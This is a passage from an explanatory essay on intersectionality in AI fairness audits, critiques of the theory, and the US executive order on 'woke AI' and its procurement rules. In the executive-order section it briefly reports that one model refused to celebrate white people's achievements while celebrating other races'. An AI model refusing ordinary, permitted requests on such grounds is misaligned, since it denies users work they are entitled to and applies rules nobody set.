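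Accuracy also matters to the people a system misjudges, whatever caused the error. Himmelreich and colleagues would require a minimum accuracy for every group, and that requirement does not rest on an explanation of why the errors occur. If a bank's identity check keeps rejecting a Black woman, her complaint does not depend on a theory of patriarchy, and fixing the check would help her even if society stayed the same.

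Kong anticipates the objection that changing society is not the job of computer scientists. Kong agrees that it is not their job alone, and proposes that they work with defendants, prisoners, judges and social workers instead of testing an algorithm only in the laboratory. This is sensible for a court system or a hospital, but the equivalent partners are harder to identify for a language model with hundreds of millions of users.

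### Too vague, or too political

Other critics think machine learning researchers should take less from the theory. Some scholars sympathetic to intersectionality have also found it vague. In 2008 Jennifer Nash, a scholar of Black feminism, objected that the theory was ambiguously defined and had no clear method. The same year, the sociologist Kathy Davis argued that this vagueness had helped it succeed, because scholars with different aims could all use it. Turcios and colleagues cite the political scientist Ange-Marie Hancock for the view that intersectionality does not fit a paradigm of generalizable and validated findings. They call it a critical theory, which aims to transform unjust systems as well as describe them.

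For an engineer, that is close to conceding the objection. The two reviews' opposite verdicts on the same projects also suggest that even specialists struggle to apply the theory consistently. However, the specific hypotheses researchers have drawn from it, such as those about masking and interactions, are either true or false of a given product.

The complaint about politics has a basis in the reviews. Ovalle and colleagues ask whether authors say they are committed to social justice and whether they aim to dismantle an injustice, "rather than solely documenting it". These questions concern what a researcher wants to achieve, so someone could measure error rates flawlessly and still fail them. Ovalle and colleagues also describe their outlook as informed by decolonial theory and favor reparations for historical injustices.

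Someone can therefore accept the measurements without accepting intersectionality's political program. IBM's product misclassified about a third of darker-skinned women in 2017, and that finding doesn't depend on whether universities should give Black women a better chance of admission. Political opponents of intersectionality also use subgroup comparisons. The conservative blog Legal Insurrection, for instance, publicized the audit in which language models favored Black and female job candidates. Values still affect which groups an auditor checks and which errors the auditor counts, but they don't determine the result.

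### The executive order on "woke AI"

The political objection became US policy on July 23, 2025, when President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). The word "intersectionality" appears once in the order, in the opening statement of purpose, where Trump calls diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) a destructive ideology. He defines DEI in AI as including distorted facts about race or sex, manipulated representation of race or sex in a model's output, discrimination by race or sex, and the "incorporation of concepts like" critical race theory, unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism.

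The binding part of the order is narrower and requires federal agencies to buy only large language models developed according to two "Unbiased AI Principles". Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", they must not manipulate responses in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI", and developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. The order does not regulate models that companies sell to anyone else.

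The order restricts purchases, and its rules do not repeat the list of concepts in its opening statement. Some summaries overstate what it does. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) describes it as prohibiting AI models that incorporate or promote concepts such as intersectionality. However, the order's definitions section doesn't define DEI, so an official could use the opening statement to decide what the term covers.

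Trump's case for the order rests mainly on accuracy. The order cites one model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in generated images, and another that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people while celebrating those of other races. At the signing, he said that Americans do not want "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", according to TheGrio's *Trump signs executive order targeting his latest DEI victim* (2025). The complaint about historical images is fair, since a picture of the Founding Fathers as Black women is wrong. But it does not show that the concept of intersectionality caused the error, or that testing a model on Black women makes the model less truthful.

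### How agencies have applied the order

In December 2025 the director of the Office of Management and Budget issued instructions titled *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). They repeat both principles but drop the words "such as DEI" and do not mention intersectionality. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing rules. Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model, guidance for users and a way to report outputs that violate the principles. Agencies may also request the results of a vendor's bias tests. The instructions expire after two years unless the director extends them. The Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter in May on applying the instructions to its own purchases.

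The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, went further at first, naming diversity, equity and inclusion as examples of forbidden dogmas in an early 2026 draft of its contract clause for AI. The law firm Baker Botts warned that officials might treat a company's demographic bias testing as prohibited ideological content, even though state laws increasingly require such testing. Will (2026) reported in August, in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to parts of a later draft.

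GSA then scaled back its requirements. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the version that became mandatory for new contracts on October 19 mostly omits the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on building in ideological judgments. Contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The government may still test models for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", and suspend a model at any time.

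Critics were relieved by the changes but not satisfied. In interviews for *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman said the changes showed how unworkable the original requirement was. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, thought the shorter clause left less room for political misuse. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing models for bias but objected that nobody knows what "ideological content" means.

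The Defense Department has stayed closer to the original order. On October 20, its head of contracting policy told purchasing officials that compliance was mandatory and gave them model contract language they can adapt to each purchase (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

None of these rules clearly forbids a subgroup audit of a language model, and the order condemns discrimination by race or sex. GSA's clause gives contractors a reason to run such an audit. They must report within seven days any material change to a model that materially increases bias in its output, and they can hardly do that without measuring the bias. Developers who adjust a model to produce equal outcomes, or to favor a disadvantaged group as Kong proposes for admissions, face a greater risk, because an official could reasonably read the order as treating that as discrimination.
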